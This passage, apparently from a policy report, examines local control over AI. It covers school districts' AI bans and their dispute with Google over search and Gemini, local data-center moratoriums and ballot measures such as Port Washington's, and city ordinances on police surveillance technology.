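Plutzer, Branch and Reid (2020), in *Teaching evolution in U.S. public schools*, repeated most of the questions with 752 teachers in 2019. They sorted teachers by what they said they emphasized in class and applied the same categories to the 2007 answers:

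| What teachers emphasized | 2007 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution as established science, with no support for creationism | 51% | 67% |
| Both evolution and creationism as valid science | 23% | 12% |
| Creationism as valid science, and not evolution | 8.6% | 5.6% |
| Neither | 18% | 15% |

The 67 percent is up from 51 percent on the same measure, a large increase. The earlier 28 percent came from a stricter test, so it isn't comparable. Teachers also nearly doubled the time they spent on human evolution, from 4.1 class hours to 7.7. But a third of them still gave creationism some standing or avoided taking a position. If that third have classes of ordinary size, they teach roughly 1.3 million of the about 3.9 million students who complete a general biology course each year.

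The true number may be higher. Teachers were describing their own lessons, and those who skip an awkward subject may not admit it. Also, 60 percent of the teachers asked did not reply, though Plutzer and colleagues compared those who replied with those who didn't and found the sample broadly representative.

The improvement came partly from new teachers replacing old ones and partly from experienced teachers changing what they did. The researchers credit better training and a new set of national science standards, which 20 states had adopted and 24 more had drawn on. The timing fits that explanation, since the Dover ruling was already in place when the 2007 survey found so much caution. The improvement took twelve years, whereas New York's limits on AI last one school year, and the products will have changed several times before teachers get used to any rule about them.

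The cautious teachers were often closer to their neighbors' views than the courts were. In a 2005 Pew poll that Berkman and Plutzer cite, 57 percent of Americans wanted schools to teach creationism alongside evolution. Others wanted creationism taught instead, which left only 22 percent who supported teaching evolution alone. A biology teacher who softens lessons on evolution is therefore exercising a kind of local control one level below the school board, probably under more pressure from parents than any board member.

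In *Evolution, Creationism, and the Battle to Control America’s Classrooms*, Berkman and Plutzer ask whether teachers, guided by their training and professional norms, should have the final decision on what they teach. The question is hard because some teachers have used their discretion to water down evolution, while others have used it to defend evolution. In Dover, for example, the science teachers refused to read the board's statement on intelligent design.

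### Sex education as policy and as taught

Sex education teachers also departed from the official approach. In 1999 Jacqueline Darroch and colleagues surveyed teachers in grades 7 to 12 nationwide, and 23 percent of those who taught sex education said they presented abstinence as the only way to prevent pregnancy and disease. Of those, 39 percent also told students that birth control and condoms can be effective. A strict abstinence-only policy would rule that out, and about a third of districts with a sex education policy had such a rule at the time. The survey did not match teachers to their districts' policies, so it can't show how many were breaking a rule, but it does show that a course's label was a poor guide to what students heard.

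Nobody can check whether teachers follow rules about what they say in class without sitting in the room. This is true of the AI lessons New York now requires in high school. A teacher who has never used a chatbot can read out the slides, and one who dislikes the policy can spend the time criticizing it. The district will be able to count the lessons but check little else.

A block on district laptops is different because it needs no cooperation from teachers. It should be the easiest AI rule to carry out.

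### AI use before and after the bans

Use of AI in schools grew mostly without rules. In RAND's 2025 surveys, 54 percent of students and 53 percent of English, math and science teachers said they had used AI for school, and both figures had risen by more than 15 points in a year or two. Only 45 percent of principals said their school or district had any policy or guidance on AI, and more than 80 percent of students said no teacher had explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork. Many teachers therefore had no policy to follow, and a board that voted in 2026 was regulating a practice that was already common.

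Many children also use AI without deciding to. Three-quarters of Americans aged 9 to 17 use the AI summaries in search results, according to a 2026 Common Sense Media survey that Grabenstein cites. Common Sense Media also tested the AI in Google Search on 180 homework assignments, and Torney reports that it completed all of them. The group campaigns against these features, but the test is simple, and students who can get finished assignments from Google Search don't need a chatbot to do their homework.

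Los Angeles's AI ban had a gap on the school district's own machines. When administrators disclosed the ban on September 2, they had already disabled AI Mode, the version of Google Search that works like a chatbot. But AI Overview, the summary at the top of ordinary results, stayed until mid-November, according to ABC News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026). For about eleven weeks, a student who looked something up on a school laptop could still get an answer written by AI, even though the district had one of the strictest AI rules in the country.

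This can happen even if nobody ignores the rule, because the ban covered a category of technology and someone then had to find every place where it appeared. A parent in Berkeley, California, who is suing Google told KQED that teachers there have to "play Whack-a-Mole" as the company turns on new features (*Berkeley Parent Joins Class Action Lawsuit Against Google Classroom AI*, 2026).

The rules hardly apply outside school, where students do most of their homework. A school year of 180 days at six and a half hours a day is about 1,200 hours, or a fifth of the time a child is awake. No one knows how much students in New York and Los Angeles have shifted to their own devices since September, because filters on school equipment don't record what students do on their phones.

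Approval does not guarantee use. Los Angeles teachers barely used the curriculum on their iPads, and the Tennessee students mostly ignored their AI tutor. A board's vote changes what is available in school, and a ban probably does so more reliably than a purchase.

### Google's November announcement

Google's dispute with schools began when it turned on Gemini in Classroom by default in August 2026. The company pointed out that it had announced the plan in June (Education Week, 2026), but the complaints continued. In late October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked Google to explain its research, according to *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools* (Keith, 2026).

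On November 3 Google reversed the default. In the coming months it would switch off Gemini, Gemini in Classroom and Gemini Notebook for all K-12 students, and each would stay off until an administrator turned it on. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the list also included Google Search. Google said it had surveyed administrators and teachers, and that "schools should have control over AI in their classrooms", according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026).

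For Gemini, this was close to what critics of the August launch had wanted, because somebody in each district would now have to decide to use it. They did not get the same for search, because a district could not have Google Search without AI summaries. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told The New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated", and that students in schools that ban AI would see a message from their school saying that search was unavailable.

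Google's technical argument depends on what counts as AI. Search engines used machine learning to rank pages long before they wrote summaries, and school districts have not objected to the ranking. They object to the written answer at the top of the page. Districts have shown that they can hide it on students' screens, but to offer a search engine without it, Google would have to build and maintain a separate version, mostly for customers who pay it little. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off the AI features, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Los Angeles Schools Block Google's AI Features, Consider Dropping Tech Giant's Products* (2026).

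### Filters in Los Angeles and Chicago

The Los Angeles school district at first said only that it was reviewing the announcement. On Friday, November 13, the school board's AI committee met, and members of the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens spoke. Merod (2026) reported in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* that board member Kelly Gonez called Google's move a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". Jack Kelanic, the district's chief information officer, told the meeting, to applause, that the district was not bound to Google's products, and by Monday the AI summaries were gone.

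As with the September ban, district staff acted without an announcement and the public found out afterwards. Bridie Lee of Schools Beyond Screens told the Associated Press that the change was "the talk of the playground", and her group asked parents for videos of their children's screens before the district confirmed it. Officials called the suspension temporary and did not say how they had done it, though they probably used another company's filter. Fairfax County, Virginia, had developed its own browser plug-ins for the same purpose.

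In Chicago, students, teachers and parents protested across the street from a Google office on November 11, according to a photograph in Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). On December 3 the district's chief information officer, Ed Wagner, told a school board committee that his office would update its filters that night, test them for a week and then block the summaries in every school. Kelleher reports that Wagner had also begun talking to other search companies, which Wagner did not name.

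These filters work for now, but they leave the districts dependent on Google in another way, because a filter has to recognize the summary to hide it and Google can redesign the page at any time. Once the new defaults take effect, a district that wants search will presumably have to accept the AI features and then filter them out. Los Angeles and Fairfax County have technicians who can keep the filters working, but a district of 2,000 students may have only one, who also repairs equipment such as projectors.

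### The lawsuit and the calls for an investigation

On December 1 parents from eight states sued Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI laboratory DeepMind in the federal court in Marshall, Texas. They are asking for an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, not for money, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Their lawyers' press release, Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), makes two main accusations: that Google knowingly sold schools a defective product that harms children's minds, education and privacy, and that it used its monopoly in education to coerce schools into taking AI. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but that case was not about schools.

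Google answered that it builds tools "designed to support classroom learning" and not to maximize screen time, and that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms. It said it would review the claims.

As of December 5, four days after the parents sued, no judge had ruled on anything. They filed the case as a class action on behalf of millions of families, so a judge will have to decide whether eight parents can represent them all. Google will probably ask the court to dismiss the suit before that. Its November announcement helps it argue that it compels nobody, because Gemini stays off until a school turns it on. The parents will reply that a school that leaves Gemini off loses search. They will also have to show that the AI itself caused harm, but trials so far have found small gains, no clear effect from the chatbot, or losses that may have had another cause.

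If the parents won everything they asked for, the order would also remove Gemini from districts whose boards had approved it. Eight families would have decided the matter for every district through one court, much as opponents of *Man: A Course of Study* did through one federal agency in the 1970s. A narrower order, requiring Google to offer search and AI separately, would leave the choice to school boards.

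Members of Congress have asked for something closer to the narrower remedy. In a letter on the day of the lawsuit, three House Democrats, Greg Casar, Becca Balint and Pramila Jayapal, asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google for preventing schools from limiting students' access to AI. Nearly 40 members backed the letter, according to *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (Charles, 2026). They accused Google of using its dominance in search to leapfrog competitors that sell AI tutoring. Neither agency has to act on the letter. Senator Ed Markey, also a Democrat, had already said that Google was putting schools in an "impossible position" (CBS News, *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy*, 2026).

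### What two large districts can bargain with

Google depends less on any one district than the district depends on Google. New York's moratorium covers about 600,000 students and Los Angeles's about 378,000. According to the parents' complaint, more than 150 million students use Google products in schools, so the two districts' combined 978,000 students equal at most about 0.65 percent of that total.

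That figure understates the two cities' position, partly because its base of 150 million students is worldwide. An American base is fairer, since American boards, courts and legislators are the ones pressing Google. According to an earlier lawsuit over student privacy, reported in Government Technology's *California Parents Sue Google, Alleging It Tracks Students*, almost 70 percent of US schools use Google's Workspace for Education. If the same share of students use it, that is about 34 million of the country's 49 million public school pupils, and the two cities' covered students are 2.9 percent of them.

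The 978,000 figure also excludes New York's high school students. There are about 294,000 of them, if the 50,000 pilot places cover 17 percent. A moratorium can apply only through eighth grade, but a district that replaced Google would probably do so for all its students.

| Group of students | Number | Share of 150 million users worldwide | Share of about 34 million US users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the two moratoriums | 978,000 | 0.65% | 2.9% |
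| All students in the two districts | 1.27 million | 0.85% | 3.7% |
| Large urban districts acting together | 4.9 million | 3.3% | 14% |

The last row is a rough estimate for the Council of the Great City Schools, the association that Chicago is working with on its AI policy. Its roughly 80 member districts have about 7 million students, and the estimate is based on the assumption that 70 percent of them use Google.

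The two largest districts have more influence than even the 3.7 percent figure suggests, because other districts watch them. Chicago promised its filter seventeen days after the summaries disappeared in Los Angeles. By then Chicago officials knew that a filter was possible and that Google had not retaliated. Google changed its own default two months after New York and Los Angeles both announced limits on the same day. The senators' inquiry and the bad publicity over the August launch may have mattered as much as the moratoriums. But Google would have had little reason to change the default if it had worried only about 0.65 percent of its users.

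Students are also worth more to Google than the schools' fees suggest. The parents' lawyers allege that Google's aim in schools is to create lifelong customers. If they are right, Google loses far more than one account when a child spends twelve years on another company's software.

But the strength of a threat to leave depends on the district's willingness to carry it out, and neither city has left. The moratoriums took AI off students' screens but left them their Chromebooks, which are in about 80 percent of American classrooms. Google also depends less on each member than inBloom did.

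Google has tied AI to search, the product that schools can most easily replace. A district can change the search engine on its laptops without touching email, documents or assignments. Districts were already looking at alternatives in November, but they may find fewer than they hoped, because other search engines have added AI answers too.

Joint purchasing would help small districts most. If testing another search engine, checking its privacy terms and setting it up costs $500,000 in staff time whatever the district's size, that is $1.32 per student in Los Angeles and $125 in a district of 4,000 students, which would never do it. Spread over the Council's 7 million students, it is 7 cents each. A group can also ask for things that no single member could get, such as a search product with a separate AI switch, or advance notice of new features like the notice that Prince George's County writes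 into its contracts.

Texas showed with textbooks that a buyer can change what everyone receives without making up a majority of the market. If Google made an AI-free version of Search for fourteen percent of its American students, offering it to the rest would cost little more. The Texas case is also a warning, because teachers in other states had no say in the objections the Gablers raised there.

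So far the only joint work in Chicago's account is on policy, and nobody there has mentioned a shared contract. Such a contract would take some control away from the boards that joined it. New York's school boards could not leave inBloom on their own, so a board would want the right to leave the group. But a group whose members can leave whenever they like has less leverage over a vendor.

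## City and county decisions on data centers and police surveillance

City councils and county commissions start with more power over AI companies than school boards have. Google could probably do without any one school district as a customer, but a company that wants to build a data center on a particular piece of land has to deal with the local government that zones it. Councils and commissions also pay for the police, so they can refuse to buy a camera system. The disputes resemble those in schools, with crowded meetings, petitions and wording copied from elsewhere. Organizing early seems to have mattered more than organizing in large numbers.

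### Port Washington, from proposal to construction

Port Washington, Wisconsin, is a small city half an hour north of Milwaukee. Its officials first presented the idea of a data center at a council work session on January 7, 2025. Two weeks later the council agreed to annex 1,900 acres from the neighboring town, which would put the land under the city's zoning. The developer, Cloverleaf Infrastructure, had not yet found a technology company for the site, according to FOX6's *Port Washington data center project; city, town approves annexation agreement*.

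The council took most of the year to complete the remaining steps. The City of Port Washington's *Fact sheet* (2025) records a listening session with the mayor in March, a new zoning district for technology in April and the rezoning of the site in May. In June Vantage Data Centers announced that it would use the site. The council approved a development agreement with Vantage in August, and most of the main votes were unanimous. FOX6's *Port Washington data center development agreement approved* reported that the residents who spoke at the August meeting seemed to be unanimously opposed. One of them, Kris Ekman, said the council could "just come out right now and say that our words do not matter."

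Port Washington's failure was different from Kanawha County's in 1974, when hardly anyone spoke until the board had adopted the books. The city held several hearings before it committed itself. It says residents' comments shaped the zoning code, and its plan commission added rules on native plants and the height of the earth banks that would screen the site. These comments changed how Vantage would build, but opponents wanted to stop it from building at all. Residents also did not know who would use the site until after the council had rezoned it. In December 2026 a judge ruled that the city had failed to respond properly to a records request about the project, and awarded damages to the neighbor who had sued (Gaul 2026, *Port Washington neighbors say data center records ruling against city validates their concerns*).

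Opponents had their greatest success after the council had made its decisions. In November 2025 the council created a tax increment district, where the extra property tax from new development helps pay for that development. Vantage would pay about $175 million up front for sewers, water lines and other infrastructure, and the city would repay it from the taxes on the campus. A residents' group, Great Lakes Neighbors United, collected more than 1,000 signatures for an ordinance requiring a referendum on any new district above $10 million. The ordinance passed in April 2026 by 2,710 votes to 1,371, according to Civic Media's *Data Center Backlash* (2026).

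Turnout was nearly 51 percent, so about a third of all registered voters voted yes. That is much better evidence of local opinion than a crowded meeting or a petition. But the question was about public money for future projects, and some people who voted yes may have welcomed the data center. The ordinance could not affect Vantage's district, as the city had pointed out before the council considered the petition.

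County judge Adam Gerol dismissed lawsuits from both sides. In September he dismissed the residents' challenge to Vantage's tax district, according to Schulz (2026) in *Judge Dismisses Challenge To Port Washington Data Center Subsidy*. In October he dismissed a suit by business groups against the referendum ordinance. Schulz reported that the groups had argued the ordinance would drive away housing and jobs as well as data centers, and that they may appeal.

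The opponents had won a say over the next large project, but they had not stopped the campus that led them to organize, which was by then under construction. It was an $8 billion project when the council approved the agreement, according to *Port Washington approves development agreement for $8 billion data center* (Duran, 2025). By September 2026 it was a $15 billion project for Oracle and OpenAI, and residents were getting their first look inside, according to *Port Washington residents get first look inside Wisconsin's $15-billion Vantage data center* (Campos, 2026).

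### Pausing before approval

Lysander, a town near Syracuse, New York, acted much earlier. A developer had proposed a 300-megawatt data center on 120 acres there. On May 7, 2026, more than 350 residents came to a town board meeting to oppose it, and the board unanimously passed a six-month moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026). The town had no agreement with the developer to break. In July Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a pause of up to a year in state environmental permits for any data center of at least 50 megawatts, so the Lysander project would probably have stalled even without the town's vote.

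A moratorium on data centers stops a local government from accepting or processing applications while it writes rules for them. Most last six to eighteen months. Courts usually accept a pause with an end date and a purpose, and are more skeptical of one that the local body keeps renewing. A pause may also come too late to affect projects already under review. Orangetown, in the Hudson Valley, passed a moratorium in August 2026 that did not cover a second data center that the company DataBank already had before the planning board (Guerra, 2026, *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium*).

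Zoning lasts longer, because a council can take data centers off the list of permitted uses, but affected landowners can make such a change harder to pass. The town board of Lansing, New York, voted 3–2 in November 2026 to prohibit data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Under state law, a formal protest by the owners of enough of the affected land raises the required majority to three-quarters, or four of the board's five votes. Landowners filed a petition, and the town's lawyers were still checking whether it qualified, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026). A farmer hoping to sell to a developer can thus use the protest procedure much as neighbors do.

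Developers can also sue. Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*, reports that Hill County, Texas, rescinded its moratorium after a developer sued for $100 million, and that Olive Branch, Mississippi, dropped its own almost as soon as it was sued. Dover's school board ignored its lawyer's warning about intelligent design partly because it thought someone else would pay, but a rural county facing a $100 million claim can't expect that. Monterey Park, California, reduced the risk by asking voters to approve a permanent ban in June 2026, and 88 percent did. The council expected a ban passed by voters to be harder to challenge than one passed by its five members.

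A moratorium does little good if the government doesn't use the time. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that governments must spend the pause gathering data and sharing it with residents. Social Circle, Georgia, used its moratorium roughly as the law intends, letting it lapse once the city had passed regulations. Other places bargain instead. St. Louis negotiated about $15 million in community benefits from one developer, along with hiring and wage targets.

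### How many moratoriums there are

Published counts of local moratoriums in 2026 range from 54 to more than 300. Most of the difference comes from when people counted and what they included.

| Who counted | When (2026) | Number | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Data Center Moratorium Tracker | April | 69 | 50 active pauses and 4 permanent bans, plus others proposed, in preparation or expired |
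| *Moratorium Nation* | April | 148 | Measures in force, including those on solar, wind, batteries and cryptocurrency mining |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | July | 54 | Local data center moratoriums |
| National League of Cities | August | 76 | Places that at least attempted a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully |
| GatherGov | September | 270 | Places that had adopted a moratorium |

Deseret News (2026) added to the confusion by describing all 69 entries in the first tracker as active, but Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US* counted 50 active pauses and 4 permanent bans among them. That total of 54 matches the Bipartisan Policy Center's figure from three months later, reported in Modrich's *Local Governments Push Back Against Data Center Development* (2026), so the center may have used the same list. *Moratorium Nation* (2026) covers a different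 question, since a county that has paused wind farms may have no view on data centers.

The low counts are certainly too low. Almost 40 local governments in Georgia alone have approved some form of moratorium, according to a Georgia Tech tracker cited in Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). GatherGov, a company that monitors local meetings, found 45 Georgia jurisdictions at some formal stage, which is consistent with the tracker. GatherGov's count is probably the closest to the truth because the company searches the records of thousands of local governments and doesn't wait for news reports. But it sells this monitoring to developers, it used a language model to sort the discussions, and its categories add up to more than its total of 632 places taking formal action. Adding the 25 extended moratoriums to the 270 gives 295, close to the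 figure in The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*.

Even 300 is less than 1 percent of the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities and towns, though most of those will never get a data center proposal. But the number has grown quickly from the eight moratoriums the first tracker listed in May 2025. Councils copy one another, as school boards did with the Gablers' textbook reviews. GatherGov found meeting records from 88 places that cite another government's moratorium as a model or a reason to act.

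### How much construction opponents have stopped

The most quoted figures on local opposition to data centers come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, according to PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026) reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833, in 49 states, three months later. 10a Labs publishes a summary but sells the project-by-project data, so most readers can't check individual cases.

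The $130 billion combines projects that developers abandoned with projects that are only late. Data Center Watch separated the two in its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, and found $18 billion (28 percent) blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years. If the same share applied in early 2026, about $37 billion of the $130 billion would be blocked, but that is only a guess because the share could easily differ.

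The effect of opposition is also hard to separate from other causes of withdrawal or delay. Natelli Investments withdrew its plans for a 250-megawatt data center campus in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions, but it blamed a change in the zoning rules. In Tonawanda, New York, hundreds of residents attended a meeting about a $2 billion data center in June 2026, when the application was already on hold because of a backlog at the state's grid operator. Counting every contested and delayed project as a result of protest would wrongly include the Tonawanda one.

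A developer that loses one site may also build on another. Robert Montejo, a lawyer who represents data center developers, told Modrich that broad moratoriums could push projects toward places with more predictable rules. The value of blocked projects therefore measures what opponents kept out of particular communities, and is a much weaker guide to how much the country will build.

### The November 2026 votes

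Local voters decided 41 ballot measures about data centers on November 3, 2026, and favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They passed 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They defeated 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed data centers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Janesville, Wisconsin, passed a measure similar to Port Washington's. Janesville's measure gives voters the final say on development of a former General Motors site if it costs more than $450 million.

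These lopsided results overstate how uniform opinion is across the country. By the types Bonatesta lists, 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, including four separate rezonings in one town, Wilmington. At least nine of the 41 were advisory. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized or where a council has reason to worry about a project. Still, all seven advisory questions that invited voters to support data centers also lost. In a June poll by Heatmap Pro, seven in ten Americans opposed a data center near their home.

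School board elections have not produced results this clear. The Chicago candidates who signed the AI pledge may have done slightly better than the others, but voters also had to consider the candidates' views on budgets and unions. A ballot measure covers one issue and can overrule officials without replacing them. Voters in Festus, Missouri, did replace officials, removing the council members who had approved a $6 billion data center, according to *Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction* (2026). The same newsletter reports that someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, and left a note reading "no data centers". Like the bombings in Kanawha County, the shooting was the work of very few people in a dispute with thousands of peaceful participants.

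### Power, water, noise and taxes

Residents' objections to data centers are easier to check than parents' objections to chatbots, because water use and noise can be metered. Port Washington expects its data center to use at most 22,000 gallons on a peak day, because the cooling system recirculates its water (City of Port Washington, December 2 fact sheet). That is roughly what 70 households use at about 300 gallons a day each. Councils and residents across the country cite water more often than any other objection, but on these figures it was one of the weaker ones in Port Washington.

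Electricity is a far bigger matter. A campus drawing 1.3 gigawatts all year would use about 11.4 million megawatt-hours, the same as a million American homes. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. If wholesale power makes up about half of a household's bill, the bill would rise by 3 to 15 percent. The range is wide because nobody knows how many planned data centers will be built or who will pay for the new power plants.

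A city council can't settle that last question, because states regulate utilities. In December 2025 Port Washington told residents that a special rate would make Vantage pay 100 percent of its power infrastructure costs. But Wisconsin's regulators did not rule on the rate until April 2026, and the utility had proposed an option for data centers to pay only 75 percent of the cost of power plants. The commission removed that option. It also set a minimum contract of 15 years and applied the terms to customers of 100 megawatts or more, instead of the 500 the utility had requested, according to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin's *PSC Overhauls We Energies' Data Center Tariff* (2026). One commissioner, Marcus Hawkins, doubted that the utility would have moved as far on transmission costs without the public's "large and loud engagement". That engagement probably did more for household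 bills than anything the opponents could have won from the council.

The city's case for the project was mostly about taxes and jobs. Homeowners paid 80 percent of the city's budget, and officials said the city would have to cut services without growth. They expected more than 4,000 construction jobs and more than 1,000 long-term jobs at Vantage and Oracle. Job forecasts varied a good deal. In January 2025, before anyone knew who would use the data center, the forecast was 50 to 100 permanent jobs, and another city fact sheet put Vantage's own staff at about 330.

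The tax benefit depends on whether Vantage would have come without the deal, which nobody can test. Opponents calculated that the tax district would return more than $458 million to the developer over 18 years, or about $25 million a year. The city answered that no taxpayer other than Vantage would put money in, and that the city, schools and county would get the full revenue once the district closed. If Vantage would have come anyway, as the opponents argued, the public lost years of revenue; otherwise, the city gave up nothing.

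Supporters also point to the national economy. Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Data Center Development*, cite an estimate that AI-related investment supplied 39 percent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. They add that these benefits are spread widely and hard to quantify, while the demands on land, power and water are local. This makes neighbors hard to persuade. The main local benefit is property tax, which goes to the place that hosts the building.

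In November, voters passed 17 full or partial bans on data centers and only one measure requiring financial guarantees. Compromise should be easier here than in disputes over classroom AI, because when people can measure a harm, they can write a limit on it into an agreement. A council can cap noise at the property line, require a developer to pay for a substation, and fine it for breaking the terms. No contract can limit how much a chatbot weakens a child's reasoning, because researchers don't agree on whether it does or how to tell. Some people may prefer bans because they distrust the developers' forecasts, which nobody can check until the buildings are running. Others object to losing farmland or to AI itself, and a noise limit doesn't address those objections. A mistake is also harder to undo, because Haverford can let its chatbot contracts lapse after a year but Port Washington can't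 reverse a 1.3-gigawatt campus that way.

### Council votes on police surveillance

Police departments have often acquired surveillance tools without a separate public vote, by using grants, donations, free trials or money from a larger budget. San Diego approved thousands of new streetlights in 2016 to save energy. The streetlights also contained cameras, and police were using the footage before most residents knew the cameras existed. A school district can similarly find that a chatbot has been added to software it already uses.

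Some cities and counties have passed ordinances to close this gap. Seattle passed an early one in 2013, Santa Clara County in California followed in 2016, and the American Civil Liberties Union began promoting a model bill that year. Under a typical ordinance, a department must publish a report on what a tool does, what it costs and what data it collects, and propose rules for using it. The council then holds a public hearing and votes before the department may buy the tool, borrow it or accept it for free. Each year the department reports on how it used the tool. Covering free tools matters because teachers in Haverford had been using free AI tools for some time before the school board voted on contracts. New York City's 2020 law is weaker because it makes the police publish their policies but doesn't give the council a vote.

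In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, which is both city council and county commission, voted 8–1 for an ordinance that, among other things, barred city departments from using facial recognition, software that identifies people from images of their faces. The police had tested the technology but were no longer using it. The ban did not cover businesses or federal agencies. Within months the supervisors had to amend it because city employees' phones used facial recognition to unlock. The Los Angeles schools had a similar problem in 2026, when their ban on generative AI missed the summaries in Google Search.

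The supervisors also could not easily stop police from getting around the ban by asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco police had requested at least five such searches since 2019. In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which among other things lets the police use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they need the supervisors' approval.

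There is little good evidence on whether these ordinances changed what police bought. Researchers have mostly studied the wording of the laws and the review process. Meg Young and colleagues, for example, examined Seattle's ordinance in 2019 and found that its reviews gave little attention to the algorithms inside the products. No one seems to have compared purchases in cities with and without an ordinance, and a fair comparison would be hard because the cities that pass one are already wary of surveillance. Councils appear to approve most of what departments request, but this doesn't show that the ordinances had no effect, because police chiefs may not request technology they expect the council to reject.

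San Diego's experience suggests that the process can be slow and still not stop a purchase. The city adopted an ordinance and created a privacy advisory board after the streetlight dispute. In 2023 the board opposed a police plan to put cameras and license-plate readers on streetlights, and the council approved it anyway. The ordinance required the city to review hundreds of tools that departments already had, and the council narrowed the ordinance in 2024. The police did have to explain the 2023 plan in public beforehand, which they had not done with the original streetlights.

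### License-plate cameras in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent disputes over police technology concern automatic license-plate readers. These cameras photograph every passing car, and software records the plate, the time and features such as make and color. Thousands of police agencies use a system that lets them search one another's cameras, made by the Atlanta company Flock Safety. Police say the cameras help them find stolen cars and suspects quickly. Residents who accepted the cameras for that purpose often did not know that officers in other states could search the same records.

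In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers were searching Flock's network on behalf of federal immigration authorities. That August an Illinois state audit found that US Customs and Border Protection could search Illinois cameras, though state law restricts sharing license plate data for immigration enforcement. Flock said it had paused its pilot programs with federal agencies. Austin had already let its contract end that summer. Evanston, Illinois, switched its cameras off and then had to order Flock to remove cameras it had reinstalled. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Santa Cruz, California, ended their contracts the following winter.

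Other cities kept the cameras. Oakland, California, which has one of the stricter surveillance ordinances, approved a new Flock contract of about $2 million in December 2025. Denver's council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension in May 2025. The mayor then extended the service for $498,500, just below the $500,000 at which Denver contracts need the council's approval. New York's school principals can buy cheaper software in much the same way. An ordinance requiring a vote on the technology whatever its price would have made the mayor go back to the council.

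The plate-reader disputes moved quickly because the system logs each search, usually with the officer's agency and a stated reason. Reporters and auditors could count the searches that mentioned immigration and show a council how its residents' data had been used. Parents who object to classroom chatbots rarely have comparable records. The logs are imperfect, since an officer can enter only "investigation" as the reason. They also don't show how much crime the cameras prevent, which is as hard to establish as how much students learn from a chatbot.

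## Whether local control makes AI deployment safer

Illinois towns bought license-plate cameras to find stolen cars, and officers in other states could look up where those towns' drivers had been. Each town made its own decision, but the effects spread well beyond the town. Economists and judges have long argued about which level of government should decide what, and much of the argument depends on whether a decision's effects stay local. The same question affects whether thousands of local decisions make AI deployment safer. Deployment, the release of a product into ordinary use, is safer when a bad product hurts fewer people and when somebody notices and corrects the mistake sooner.

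### The case for deciding locally

In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), the economist Charles Tiebout imagined many towns offering different mixes of taxes and services. In his model, families who can move freely settle where the mix suits them, so no national government has to work out what everyone wants.

Wallace Oates stated the idea more strictly in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), and economists call his version the decentralization theorem. It applies to services that cost no more to provide locally than nationally and that affect only the people in the place that provides them. For these services, residents are at least as well off when each place provides the amount that suits it as when every place provides the same amount. If families in one district want no chatbots in class and families in another want an hour a week, a national rule of half an hour suits neither.

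Justice Louis Brandeis made a different argument in 1932, when the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law requiring a license to make and sell ice. In dissent, he wrote that a state should be free to try "novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country." His argument applies even when all states want the same thing, as long as nobody yet knows how to get it. Other states can watch the experiment, and a failure hurts only the state that tried it.

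Countries that decide nationally give up the protection that local variation offers. Whiteboard Advisors (2026) reports that Poland is equipping 12,000 schools with "AI labs" and that the United Arab Emirates now requires AI lessons from kindergarten through 12th grade. If either policy is a mistake, it will affect every school, and researchers will have no schools in that country without the policy for comparison.

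Brandeis's argument depends on governments learning from one another, which political scientists study as policy diffusion. Craig Volden found in 2006 that states tended to copy the children's health insurance programs of states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. In 2008 Charles Shipan and Volden studied antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. Cities learned from those that had acted earlier, but they also imitated bigger cities and held back when they feared losing business to their neighbors. Smaller cities learned less and imitated more. Districts now mostly copy one another's wording on AI, because hardly any of them have results to copy.

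### Where the effects cross district lines

Tiebout assumed that families know what each town offers and can easily move. New York parents could not find out which applications their children were using, and few families would move because of a school's chatbot. New York City's school district also has more students than most states, so a single rule there already overrides much disagreement.

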